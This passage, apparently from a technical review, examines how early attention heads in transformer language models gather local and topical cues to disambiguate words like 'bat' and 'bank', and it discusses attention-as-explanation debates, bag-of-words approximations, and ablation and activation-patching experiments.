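Ion and colleagues combined heads from all layers, and Kaše and colleagues used only layers 8 to 12 of 12 (counting from 1), so neither study provides evidence about early heads. In both, a clustering method or classifier outside the model disambiguates the word. Researchers could adapt the approach by building the lists separately for each layer and comparing each layer with word counts from the same sentences.

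### Why translation models attend to the ambiguous word itself

One earlier result seems to count against the idea that attention gathers cues. Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, studied models that translate from German to English. An encoder turns the German sentence into vectors, and a decoder attends to those vectors as it produces each English word. Tang and colleagues expected the decoder to give more weight to context words when translating an ambiguous noun, since those words determine the right translation.

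They found the opposite. The table shows the average weight on the German word while the decoder produced its translation.

| Model | Ambiguous nouns | All nouns | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Translations were also more often correct when the ambiguous noun received more weight. Tang and colleagues conclude that this kind of attention is not the main way the models use context to choose a sense. They suggest that the encoder has already put the necessary context into the noun's vector.

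That explanation doesn't cover what happens inside the transformer's encoder. Only the attention heads there can move information between German words, so if the noun's vector contains information about its context by the time the decoder attends to it, those heads must have put it there. The result is compatible with early heads adding that information, but it doesn't show which layers or heads are responsible.

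The way Tang and colleagues combined heads also hides some attention to context. Their transformer had eight heads per layer, and they kept only the highest weight that any head in a layer gave the noun. If one head gave the noun 0.9 and the other seven attended to context words, the layer's recorded weight would still be 0.9. In one example, the German noun "Stelle" could mean a job or a location. In the last of its eight layers, the decoder did attend to the German words for "guarantees" and "people" while producing "job".

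A similar pattern could arise within BERT. If a head in layer 6 attends from "bat" mostly to "bat" itself and hardly at all to "furry", an earlier head may have already added information from "furry" to the representation of "bat". Low attention to the cue in later layers is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) questioned whether attention weights show why a model made a prediction. They mostly studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on top, on tasks such as classifying film reviews. They argued that if the weights explained the predictions, removing or altering the words with high weights should change the prediction most, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

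Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with a gradient-based measure of importance. The rank correlation between the two averaged between 0.08 and 0.47, depending on the dataset. They could also find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. In one negative review, the model gave a high weight to "waste", but moving the attention to other words, including "was", produced effectively the same prediction.

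Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the alternative weights were artificial because Jain and Wallace had inserted them separately for each review, instead of finding a trained model that would produce them. They also argued that the original weights can be meaningful even if other weights are possible, and that attention offers one explanation among several.

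Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained models with equal weights on all words to see whether attention was needed. On one news dataset the F1 score hardly changed (0.960 against 0.964), so there was little for the weights to explain. On hospital records of patients with and without diabetes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They then gave the learned weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately, and found that the weights contained useful information about which words mattered. On the diabetes records, this model scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a model they had trained to attend differently but predict the same.

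Both papers examine whether attention explains a model's final prediction. For an early head, we first need to establish only whether it brings information from "furry" to "bat". Clark and colleagues make a similar distinction, arguing that a head that has learned a grammatical relation is an interesting finding even if the model doesn't always use it. Jain and Wallace's results are compatible with such a finding, but they mean that a high attention weight alone doesn't show that the head affects the model's choice of sense.

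Researchers can adapt the equal-we
ights test to a single head by making that head's weights equal and measuring the sense separation again. If the senses of "bat" are as far apart as before, the head's preference for "furry" was not needed to separate them.

### High weights that carry little

A large attention weight adds little if the OV circuit produces a short vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues found for BERT's separators. These lengths vary widely between tokens, from 0.96 to 12.66 in one early head. If one word's vector had length 1 and another's had length 12, a weight of 0.6 on the first would contribute a shorter vector (0.6) than a weight of 0.1 on the second (1.2).

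Common words tended to have shorter vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length), but attention weights had almost no relation to frequency (0.06). A rare cue such as "marinated" may therefore contribute more than its weight suggests, and "the" may contribute less. Kobayashi and colleagues recommend multiplying the weight by the vector length. This is a better way to rank heads than using the weight alone, but it doesn't show whether the vector pushes the target towards the right sense.

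Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, found a further problem in BERT-base. In a long enough text, many different sets of weights produce exactly the same output. As a small example, suppose a head's output is a single number, and that "furry", "the" and "saw" have values of 2, 1 and 0. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give

0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 1

and weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 also give

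0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1

The head seems to favour different words in the two cases, but the rest of the model receives the same output. This happens because the text has more tokens than the output has independent numbers. Each head in BERT-base outputs 64 numbers, so the problem arises in texts of more than 64 tokens. It should not affect short test sentences like those with "bat", but it could affect a study of domain cues in whole paragraphs.

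For long texts, Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the attention weights that cancels out and analysing the rest, which they call effective attention. On passages like those Clark and colleagues used, this removed the peak in attention to separators in the middle layers. This result agrees with the evidence from vector lengths that attention to separators contributes very little.

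### Tokens that already contain other words

After the first layer, a token's vector also contains information from other tokens. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much each input token contributes to each later vector by measuring how sensitive the vector is to small changes in the input. In BERT-base, the median contribution of a token's own input was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12.

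The word at that position was still the largest single contributor in every case through the first three layers. Even at layer 12, a trained linear transformation matched 93% of tokens to the right input word. So it is usually reasonable to call a vector the vector for "approved", but by layer 2 it may also contain a good deal of information from "loan". Among the other words, the nearest contributed most, particularly in the early layers, and distant words became more important later.

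This may help to explain Jain and Wallace's low correlations, because their recurrent networks mixed information between words before the attention layer. When they used a simpler network that kept the words separate, the average correlations with the gradient-based measure rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. The equivalent in a transformer is the first layer, where no mixing has happened yet. A first-layer weight on "furry" therefore refers to "furry" alone, which makes attention easier to interpret there than in any later layer.

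### Heads with several unrelated behaviours

Even a strong and well-controlled preference for cues may be only part of what a head does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic for examining heads on a wide range of text, and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5. An earlier study of how the model tracks line length had found an early head that attends from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head showed two other behaviours. In years such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776", it attends from "776" to "1". In long words, it attends from a later piece to an earlier one, as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

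A head with several unrelated behaviours, like this one, is called polysemantic, a term that has nothing to do with polysemous words. Luger and colleagues checked that the three behaviours also formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. But the examples had left their description of the behaviour with years incomplete. When the researchers tried different years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

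Polysemantic heads seem to be common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) looked at the ten learned features most associated with each head in GPT-2 Small, and estimated that about 90% of heads perform at least two tasks. The method can misjudge individual heads, so the paper checked one head, in layer 10 (counting from 0) of 12, without using the features. It built a set of test texts for each of two tasks and disabled each head in the layer in turn. Disabling this head did the most damage on both sets.

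A study that uses only sentences with ambiguous nouns can't detect what else a head does. A head that attends from "bat" to "furry" might also match brackets or link the parts of a name, and disabling it would then damage more than disambiguation. Disambiguation may also be just one case of a broader behaviour, such as linking nouns to their modifiers. Luger and colleagues examined a head known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions and concluded that it probably has one broader behaviour, retrieving whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat. To check for both problems, one can collect the passages of ordinary text where the head's output is largest and see how many involve an ambiguous word.

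### A head that attends to "a" because of Zambia

Luger and colleagues also found a clear case of attention that the words alone don't explain. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, a head in the middle layers attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to "a", in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The passage had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit.

Other tests suggested that this head attends strongly between places that do not belong together. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country when one was actually in another, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four 98% of the time. A head of this kind might attend from an ambiguous word such as "bat" to the cue that conflicts with its sense, so an investigator should not assume that the most attended word supports the model's interpretation.

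To explain the weight on "a", the researchers identified the features in the two vectors that contributed most to it. The strongest pair was a feature for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and a feature for Zambia at "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with the other African countries the median weight was 0.27. They then found that an earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and written the Zambian features into the vector for "a". The later head was responding to those features, which can't be guessed from the word "a" alone.

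In the sentence "In the cave she saw the large bat", a layer 3 head that attends from "bat" to "large" could also be picking up information about "cave" that earlier heads copied to "large". An investigator could test this by checking which heads in layers 1 and 2 attend from "large" to "cave", then changing "cave" to "stadium" and running the sentence again. The layer 3 head's weight on "large" might stay the same, because its QK circuit may not respond to the copied information. Its output could still change, so the investigator should record what the head writes to "bat" as well as where it attends.

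## How broad early heads gather domain words

Heads that spread their attention widely give no single word much weight, but several words about caves, wings and insects may together clearly indicate the animal sense of "bat". The most detailed account of how early heads gather such words describes the first layer of GPT-2 Small. It concerns the topic of a text rather than the senses of ambiguous words, so its relevance to disambiguation is an inference.

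### Topic and neighbouring words in older systems

In *One Sense Per Discourse*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) tested how often a word keeps the same sense throughout a text. They showed five judges pairs of sentences containing the same ambiguous noun. When both sentences came from the same encyclopedia article, the majority found the same sense in 51 of 54 pairs (94%). Their better-known figure of 98% also counts unambiguous words, which cannot change sense.

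If a word keeps its sense throughout an article, even distant words can help identify that sense. Gale and colleagues' classifier used the 100 words around the target. For each one, it divided the word's probability near the first sense by its probability near the second, and then multiplied the ratios. With ratios of 4, 2 and 0.5, for example, the product is 4, which favours the first sense. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns this into a sum, 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of word order. The classifier correctly labelled 97% of the judicial uses of "sentence" and all of the grammatical ones, but only 82% and 86% of the uses of "position" in its two senses.

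A single distant word is weak evidence, however. Yarowsky (1993), in *One Sense Per Collocation*, found that the word just after the target predicted its sense with over 92% accuracy even if the pairing had occurred only once in the training data. A word 30 positions away that had also occurred once did only 3% better than chance. When Yarowsky used only a five-word window and moved it further from the target, nouns remained fairly easy to disambiguate, while accuracy for verbs and adjectives fell much faster. A head that averages over a passage should therefore help more with a noun such as "bat" than with a verb such as "serve". In 1995 Yarowsky combined both kinds of evidence in a system that learned from unlabelled text and exceeded 96% accuracy.

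Magnini, Strapparava and colleagues used subject matter alone to choose word senses in *Using Domain Information for Word Sense Disambiguation*. They gave WordNet senses labels such as Medicine and Sport, added up the labels of the words within 50 positions of the target, giving nearer words more weight, and chose the sense that fitted best. On running text, 74.8% of the system's answers were right, but it answered for only about 48% of the words, so it found the right sense for 35.7% of all the words. Magnini and colleagues explain that most words can occur in almost any domain and so reveal little about the subject.

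### Splitting attention into position and content

In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Alex Gibson studied the 12 heads in the first of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Like BERT, GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer, so a token's key in that layer depends only on the token and its position.

Suppose the key is simply a sum of a position part and a content part. The attention score is then also a sum of two parts. The softmax exponentiates the score, and e^(a + b) equals e^a × e^b, so the attention weight becomes a product:

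weight(i) = pos(i) × content(xᵢ) / Σⱼ pos(j) × content(xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and pos(i) is the share of attention that position i would get if every token were the same. Gibson calls this pattern of shares the positional kernel. The factor content(xᵢ) measures how strongly the head weights that token. The sum in the denominator runs over every position up to the current one.

For example, take three positions with kernel values of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and content factors of 1, 1 and 4. The products are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, which sum to 1.6, so the attention weights are 0.31, 0.19 and 0.50. The last token gets the most attention even though its position has the lowest kernel value.

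The split is approximate because GPT-2 rescales each vector before the heads use it, by an amount that depends on the token and its position together. Gibson replaced the exact rescaling with an estimate and compared the resulting attention with the real attention on 100 texts. The estimate typically moved about 5% of the attention to different positions.

In the first layer, heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 (counting from 0) have similar kernels that decay slowly over roughly the last 50 tokens. Heads 3, 4 and 7 attend mainly to the last five or so, while heads 1 and 5 attend mostly to earlier copies of the current token. The heads with short kernels could therefore pick up "furry" in "furry bat", while those with long kernels could gather words from a whole passage about caves.

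### From attention weights to a bag of words

The denominator in the formula makes a head difficult to analyse, because each word's weight depends on all the other words. For a broad head, though, the denominator averages the content factors of many tokens, so it should change little from one text to another. If the tokens were independent draws from the same distribution, the variance of the denominator would be roughly proportional to

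Σⱼ pos(j)²

The sum of the squared attention weights is 1/50 for a head that spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens and 1/5 for one that spreads it evenly over five. If both heads had equally strong content preferences, the standard deviation of the softmax denominator would be about a third as large for the broad head.

Words in real text are not independent, so Gibson also measured the denominators on 1,000 texts, with "the" as the current token. Each head's denominators clustered around a typical value. They varied most for heads 0, 6 and 8 because those heads' preferences depend on whether a token is a stop word (a very common word such as "of"). Computer code, which has few ordinary stop words, produced outliers for heads 6 and 8.

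Gibson then treated each head's denominator as a constant, D, taken from a single calibration text. Two further simplifications were to give all six heads the same kernel and to ignore small effects of position on what they copy. With these changes, the heads' combined contribution to a neuron in the first feed-forward layer is approximately

Σᵢ pos(i) × c(xᵢ)

where

c(t) = Σₕ contentₕ(t) × vₕ(t) / Dₕ

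The second sum runs over the six heads, and vₕ(t) is the effect on the neuron of what head h copies from token t. For a given current token and position, c(t) is a fixed number for each word in the vocabulary, regardless of the rest of the text. Word order matters only through distance. This is a weighted "bag of words", much like Magnini and colleagues' sum of domain labels.

A broad head averages over the context words, whereas Gale and colleagues' classifier adds up the evidence from each one. In the classifier, twice as many words about judges provide twice as much evidence for the judicial sense of "sentence". The head's attention weights must sum to 1, so doubling the length of a passage while keeping the same proportion of legal words leaves the average about the same.

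Gibson tested the approximation by comparing it with the six heads' actual contributions on 1,000 texts. Across neurons, the median correlation was 0.95 and the median share of unexplained variance was 14%. The approximation did worse on unusual texts. In the Bible, which has an abnormal proportion of stop words, it consistently underestimated the contribution to a neuron that responds to religious language. The correlation can still be high in such cases because a constant shortfall doesn't affect it.

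### Neurons that respond to subject matter

Each neuron in a feed-forward layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and produces a large output only if that sum is high enough. Gibson searched the first layer's 3,072 neurons for those with at least 20 tokens whose values of c were above 5 in absolute value. At least 100 neurons qualified, and most corresponded to recognisable topics or styles.

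One neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "favour", "Labour" and "BBC" raise its input, while "favor", "color" and "Texas" lower it. Gibson found this neuron from the model's weights, even though the calibration text had not activated it. Other neurons respond to astronomy, food or computer code.

Some of the published lists suggest how topic could help settle the sense of "bat". "Nest", "habitat" and "claws" raise the input of neuron 510, and "throws", "rookie" and "lineup" raise that of neuron 1258. A passage with several words from one list could activate the corresponding neuron at "bat", even if no head attended much to any one of them.

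The neurons' labels are less reliable than the calculations. Gibson had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, name each neuron's topic from its 50 strongest tokens and leave out neurons with too many meaningless tokens, so the resulting list is tidier than the full set. Some labels are also too narrow. Neuron 1292 is labelled "Health and Nutrition", but its strongest tokens include "rivers", "deposits" and "income". Passages about rivers and about finance could both activate it, so it would help little with "bank".

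*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* gives some support to the general account using a different method. Its sparse autoencoders found features for narrow subjects, including cars and Apple technology, in the outputs of the same layer. The paper also linked head 9, one of Gibson's six broad heads, to features that track context over long distances, such as those for headlines and lists.

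### Five weak cues against one strong cue

A calculation with invented numbers shows how domain cues and local cues compare. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 25 tokens, so each gets a weight of 0.04. Five of them, such as "cave", "wings" and "insects", each contribute 3 towards the animal sense of "bat", and the rest contribute nothing. The head adds

5 × 0.04 × 3 = 0.6

Now suppose a second head gives the adjacent word "furry" a weight of 0.7, and that "furry" also contributes 3. This head adds

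0.7 × 3 = 2.1

The local cue has 3.5 times the effect of the five domain cues together. To match it, the broad head would need to put 70% of its attention on domain words, or about 18 of the 25 tokens. Ordinary text is unlikely to contain that many. Several broad heads could make up the difference, since six heads that each added 0.6 in the same direction would add 3.6, but several local heads could combine in the same way.

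Whether 0.6 is enough depends on what else affects the choice. In the table, positive totals favour the animal and negative totals favour the sports equipment. Each sports word contributes −3.

| Context | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Five animal words in 25 tokens | 5 × 0.04 × 3 | 0.60 |
| The same, with a default of −0.4 towards sport | 0.60 − 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Three animal words and two sports words | (3 − 2) × 0.04 × 3 | 0.12 |
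| Five animal words in 100 tokens | 5 × 0.01 × 3 | 0.15 |
| Five animal words, but "wooden" just before "bat" | 0.60 − 2.10 | −1.50 |

The other words in a passage probably contribute something too. If the 20 remaining tokens contribute independent random amounts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of 0.04 × √20, or about 0.18. Five agreeing domain words, which add 0.6, stand out from this noise, but a single one, which adds 0.12, does not. With ten domain words in 50 tokens, each weight halves and the signal stays at 0.6, but the noise falls to 0.02 × √40, or about 0.13. A longer passage on one subject therefore makes the topic signal more reliable without increasing its average size.

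Many weak cues can therefore settle a sense when they make up a good share of the passage, mostly agree, and no strong local cue favors another sense. Short test sentences rarely meet these conditions. For example, "In the cave she saw the large bat" has only one domain word. When a text begins with the end-of-text marker, the broad heads in GPT-2 Small also give that marker much of their attention for about the first 50 tokens. Testing only short sentences could therefore underestimate what these heads contribute in longer texts.

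### From topic to sense

Gibson's analysis shows how the first layer can form a summary of a passage's topic, but using that summary to choose a sense requires another step. The six heads would add a similar summary to the vector for an unambiguous word like "armchair", so a shift in a word's vector between passages about wildlife and sport is not specific to ambiguous words.

A later component would have to combine the topic with the word itself. For example, suppose a neuron's input starts at −4, and gains 3 when the current word is "bat" and 2 when the topic is sport. The input is 1 for "bat" in a passage about sport, −1 for "bat" in a passage about wildlife, and −2 for "armchair" in a passage about sport. Only the first is positive, so the neuron would respond specifically to the sports sense of "bat". Gibson didn't look for such neurons.

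The analysis also mostly used "the" as the current token. The kernels depend only weakly on that choice, but the content factors may depend on it more. A first-layer query depends only on the current token and its position, so a researcher could easily repeat the calculation for "bat".

Extending the account to other models is harder. BERT's broad early heads can gather words from both sides of the target, and Zhao and colleagues' probes suggested a useful window much narrower than GPT-2's 50 tokens. Pythia rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. A head could therefore attend more to "cave" than to "large" at one distance and less at another, so its attention may not separate into effects of position and content. Gibson took a preliminary look at Pythia and could not rule this out.

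Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, provide a more general way to test the bag-of-words idea. For each head, they measure the average attention W(t) that a given word pays to token t when t is present, and the average vector μ(t) that the head copies from t. If no token occurs twice, the predicted output in a particular context is

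Σₜ [W(t) / Σᵤ W(u)] × μ(t)

where both sums run over the tokens in that context. The prediction takes no account of their order or distance. Subtracting it from the head's real output gives what Adler and colleagues call the mean-field deviation. It can arise because the head attended in an unusual way or because earlier layers had changed the vectors it read.

For "bat", one could check whether the predicted outputs alone separate the two senses. If they do, knowing which words are present is enough. If only the deviations separate the senses, the head must be using something else, such as word order or information that earlier heads moved. Adler and colleagues used the method to study how models learn from examples in a prompt, and found larger deviations when models relied more on the context. Applying it to "bat" would require a lot of text, since their layer-by-layer predictions tracked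 only the 1,000 most frequent tokens.

### A test that would close the gap

To find out whether the broad heads help choose a sense, a researcher could give GPT-2 Small two sets of passages of about 100 tokens, each ending in "bat". In the first set, domain words would appear throughout except in the last ten tokens. In the second, the passages would be neutral except for a cue just before "bat". Swapping the six broad heads' combined output at "bat" between an animal passage and a sports passage should change how the model continues the first set, but have little effect on the second. The reverse should hold for heads 3, 4 and 7.

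The continuation is an imperfect measure of success. After a passage about caves, the model may continue with words about wildlife because later tokens attend directly to "cave", whatever has happened to the vector for "bat". They could still do this if the swap were made only at "bat". Repeating the experiment with "armchair" would show how much of any change in the continuation comes from topic alone.

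A second experiment could disable the first layer's topic neurons at "bat" and check which sense the model chooses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-2 neurons that respond differently to different senses of a word. The model favoured the right sense in 73% of held-out sentences. Disabling the sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while disabling neurons that respond alike to both senses lowered it by less than 1. The paper's word-by-word tests used neurons at layer 6 of 12, so they don't show whether the first layer's topic neurons contribute.

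No published study seems to vary domain cues and local cues separately while intervening on individual heads. Rivière and Trott come closest, since they test whether particular heads causally affect disambiguation. However, the cues in their main sentences come directly before the noun, where a short-range head can reach them.

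## Removing heads and swapping activations

A head can attend to the right cue and write something useful without affecting the model's behaviour. To test whether the model depends on a head, researchers change the head's output while the model runs, then measure the effect on later vectors or on the predicted words.

### Four ways to intervene on a head

Ablation means disabling a component to see what the model then does worse. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, disabled heads by multiplying their outputs by zero. If o₁ to o₁₂ are the outputs of a layer's 12 heads, the layer adds

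ξ₁o₁ + ξ₂o₂ + … + ξ₁₂o₁₂

where each ξ is normally 1 and becomes 0 for a disabled head. This also removes any constant amount that the head adds to every token, which later layers may need in order to work normally. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many sentences, so the model loses only what varies from sentence to sentence.

Another option is to disable only the QK circuit. Rivière and Trott set a head's query and key matrices to zero, or to the values they had at the first training step. If nothing else enters the attention scores, zero matrices make all the scores equal, and the head spreads its attention evenly. It still copies information from the context but no longer selects where to copy it from. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) sets even attention directly, by giving each of a sentence's L tokens a weight of 1/L. *Spontaneous Context Restoration*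 (2026) does the same for GPT-style models, with the weight shared equally among the current and earlier tokens.

Activation patching replaces part of the model's activity with activity from another run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that the part can be a whole layer, a head or a single neuron. To test for word sense, a researcher could take a head's output at "bank" in a river sentence and insert it at "bank" in a money sentence.

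The invented head from "the bank approved the loan" shows how the results differ. It gave "loan" a weight of 0.65 and added (0.65, −0.65) to "bank", which started at (1, 1). Suppose that it adds (−0.65, 0.65) to "bank" in river sentences and that three quarters of the sentences used for the average are about money.

| Intervention | The head adds | "Bank" becomes | Cosine with money |
|---|---|---|---|
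| None | (0.65, −0.65) | (1.65, 0.35) | 0.98 |
| Zero output | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 |
| Average output | (0.325, −0.325) | (1.325, 0.675) | 0.89 |
| Equal attention | (0.2, −0.2) | (1.2, 0.8) | 0.83 |
| Patch from a river sentence | (−0.65, 0.65) | (0.35, 1.65) | 0.21 |

Mean ablation still pushes "bank" towards the money sense here because more of the averaged sentences were about money than rivers. With equal numbers of each, the average would be zero. Equal attention also leaves some of the money signal, since "loan" is still one of the five tokens. Only the patch moves "bank" towards the other sense, so it is the most direct test of whether the head's output carries the sense. It still needs the control described earlier, a patch from another sentence that uses "bank" in the same sense.

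### Errors in the code and in the score

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found a programming mistake in existing code that can invalidate an ablation. GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's heads and then mixes them with the output matrix. Code that zeroes a head-sized slice after the mixing removes a little of every head's contribution. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, the effects measured this way had almost no correlation with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads. A simple check is to confirm that the intervention changes only the chosen head's slice before the mixing step.

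Accuracy can also hide an effect. GPT-2 Small got 0% on Huang's arithmetic task, so no ablation could lower its score. It got 99.5% on a task of repeating a list of words, where removing a head could greatly reduce the model's confidence without changing its top choice. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer. For "bat", one could compare the log-probabilities of a wildlife continuation and a sports continuation. If the model chooses between these two and its probability for the right one falls from 90% to 60%, accuracy doesn't change, but the difference in log-probability falls from 2.20 to 0.41.

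### Control heads from the same layer

Disabling any head in an early layer may cause damage, because all the later layers receive the altered vectors. Rivière and Trott therefore compared each candidate with a head from the same layer that attended less consistently to cues. A control from another layer would not be fair, since the effect of an ablation depends on how many layers come between it and the measurement.

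*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses same-layer controls. As the researchers disabled more of the heads that seemed to handle an abstract rule, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead disabled the lowest-scoring head in the same layer as each of these heads, they had to disable almost all the heads to cause a similar drop. But the lowest-scoring head may be unusually inactive, which would exaggerate the candidate head's importance. Comparing the candidate with every other head in its layer avoids this problem. Even then, a head chosen at random from a layer of 12 has a 1 in 12 chance of having the largest effect, so a single head ranking first is only modest evidence.

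Huang chose five heads using half of the word-repetition examples, then tested them together on the other half, comparing them with 1,000 random sets of heads from the same layers. Disabling a chosen head lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.051 for the controls. Four of the five heads were in the first two of the model's 12 layers.

Disabling these heads also lowered the log-probability on arithmetic by about 0.27. The difference in their effect between the two tasks was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and it shrank in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). The chosen heads did pass this test in DistilGPT2, a smaller related model. So a head can have a large, repeatable effect that its neighbours lack and still not be specific to the task. The equivalent check for word sense is to compare the effect of disabling the head in the "armchair"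 sentences with the effect on an unrelated task.

### Following two senses through three models

Scott and colleagues ran the most direct experiments on ambiguous words in GPT-style models. They tested GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) on homonyms and on words that have gained a newer sense, such as "mouse" for the computer device. They first measured the cosine distance between a word's vectors in two contexts. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer, to see which next words the model would predict from that vector.

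They compared the two sets of predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(w) log[P(w) / Q(w)]

where P(w) and Q(w) are the probabilities of the next word w in the two contexts. The result is 0 if the predictions are identical. The table shows the cosine distances for homonyms, as means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models. The early groups contain the first 4, 7 and 15 layers.

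| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The distance peaked in the middle layers and then shrank, although in Qwen it rose again in the last layer. But the predictions kept diverging. In GPT-2, the average KL divergence rose from 2.08 in early layers to 10.70 in middle layers and 16.45 in late ones. Divergence was also greatest in the late layers of Llama and Qwen, and the words with newer senses followed the same pattern.

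The early layers may encode the sense despite their low divergence, because the output step is designed for the last layer's vectors and may decode earlier ones poorly. Scott and colleagues also did not correct the raw distances for the crowding of vectors into a narrow cone, which weakens them as evidence.

As a control, they measured how much word order alone changes a vector in Llama, using pairs such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distance for the same word was 0.113 in early layers, 0.223 in middle layers and 0.190 in late ones. The homonym distances were larger at every layer, so word order cannot explain them. But the homonym sentences, unlike the reordered ones, usually differ in vocabulary as well as sense. Ruling out an effect of vocabulary would require a control word with only one sense, such as "armchair".

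### Swapping the word's whole vector

Scott and colleagues then took the target word's vector from one context, inserted it at the same layer in the other, and let the model continue. They counted how many of the ten most likely next words matched those of the source context. The ranges below cover swaps in both directions for homonyms.

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
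| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

Scott and colleagues kept only pairs whose predictions overlapped by less than 0.4 before any swap, so an overlap of 0.34 could mean that the early swaps did almost nothing. A second measure supports this reading. It divides the KL divergence between the swapped and original predictions by the divergence between the swapped and source predictions. A value below 1 means that the predictions stayed closer to the original. In GPT-2, the median was 0.11 to 0.14 in early layers, 22 to 25 in middle layers and 820 to 1,033 in late layers.

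Some of the sentence pairs, such as the one about going to the bank for money or for fishing, raise a problem. Swapping the vectors for "bank" in that pair cannot change anything, as explained earlier, yet the average overlap in late layers was about 0.95. Anyone reusing these figures should first check which word's vector each swap replaced.

A third experiment set the residual stream to zero at one layer and measured how much the differences between contexts shrank in later layers. In GPT-2, the cosine distance fell by about 100% after early ablations but only 10 to 11% after late ones. In Qwen, it fell by about 100% after early and middle ablations and 5% after late ones. Llama's distances never fell by more than about 14%, but the divergence between its predictions fell by at least 95% wherever the ablation took place.

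### Why a weak early swap does not make early layers unimportant

A swap replaces only the target word's vector and leaves the cue in the receiving sentence, where later heads can still attend to it. The swap results therefore don't establish that early layers contribute little to disambiguation.

For example, suppose that in a sentence about money, "bank" has the vector (1.65, 0.35) after the first layer, and a researcher replaces it with the river vector (0.35, 1.65). If two later heads attend to the money cue and each add (0.65, −0.65), "bank" returns to (1.65, 0.35), and the swap seems to have had no effect. But the first layer had separated the senses, and later layers might have used that separation without the swap.

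The method also partly causes the high overlap in late layers. At the last layer, the vector at a word's position fully determines the model's prediction of the next word, so replacing the whole vector there must produce the source context's prediction, regardless of which layer resolved the sense. The late swaps show that the vectors still carry the difference after moving closer together, but not that late layers created it.

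The results also depend on where the model gives its answer. In *Context Is King* (2026), the swapped vector belongs to an item that a question asks about, and the answer appears at a later position. Swaps in the middle layers changed the answer in larger Gemma and Qwen models, but in models of 2 to 9 billion parameters only swaps in early layers worked. A late swap comes after information from the item's vector has reached the other words. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes that patching results also depend on the prompts, the size of the patched component and the measure of success.

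The layer ablations are weak evidence for the opposite conclusion, that early layers matter a great deal in GPT-2 and Qwen, because zeroing the residual stream erases the word's embedding and everything the previous layers added, as well as the chosen layer's output. Scott and colleagues also always left at least the first two layers intact, so this experiment doesn't test the heads there.

Better evidence that early layers matter comes from Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*. They gave a 42-layer Gemma 2 model a cue such as "I am holding a fishing rod", followed by "I see a bank. Is it a geographical feature?", with unrelated sentences added to make the task harder. They blocked all other words from attending to the cue, five layers at a time. Accuracy fell when they blocked early layers, but not when they blocked layers from about halfway through the network onward.

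This suggests that the model takes in the cue in its first half, but doesn't show that the information went through "bank", because the words of the question also lost access to the cue. Lepori and colleagues therefore took the vector for "bank" from a prompt without the unrelated sentences and inserted it into the harder prompt. This improved the answers much more than adding random noise did.

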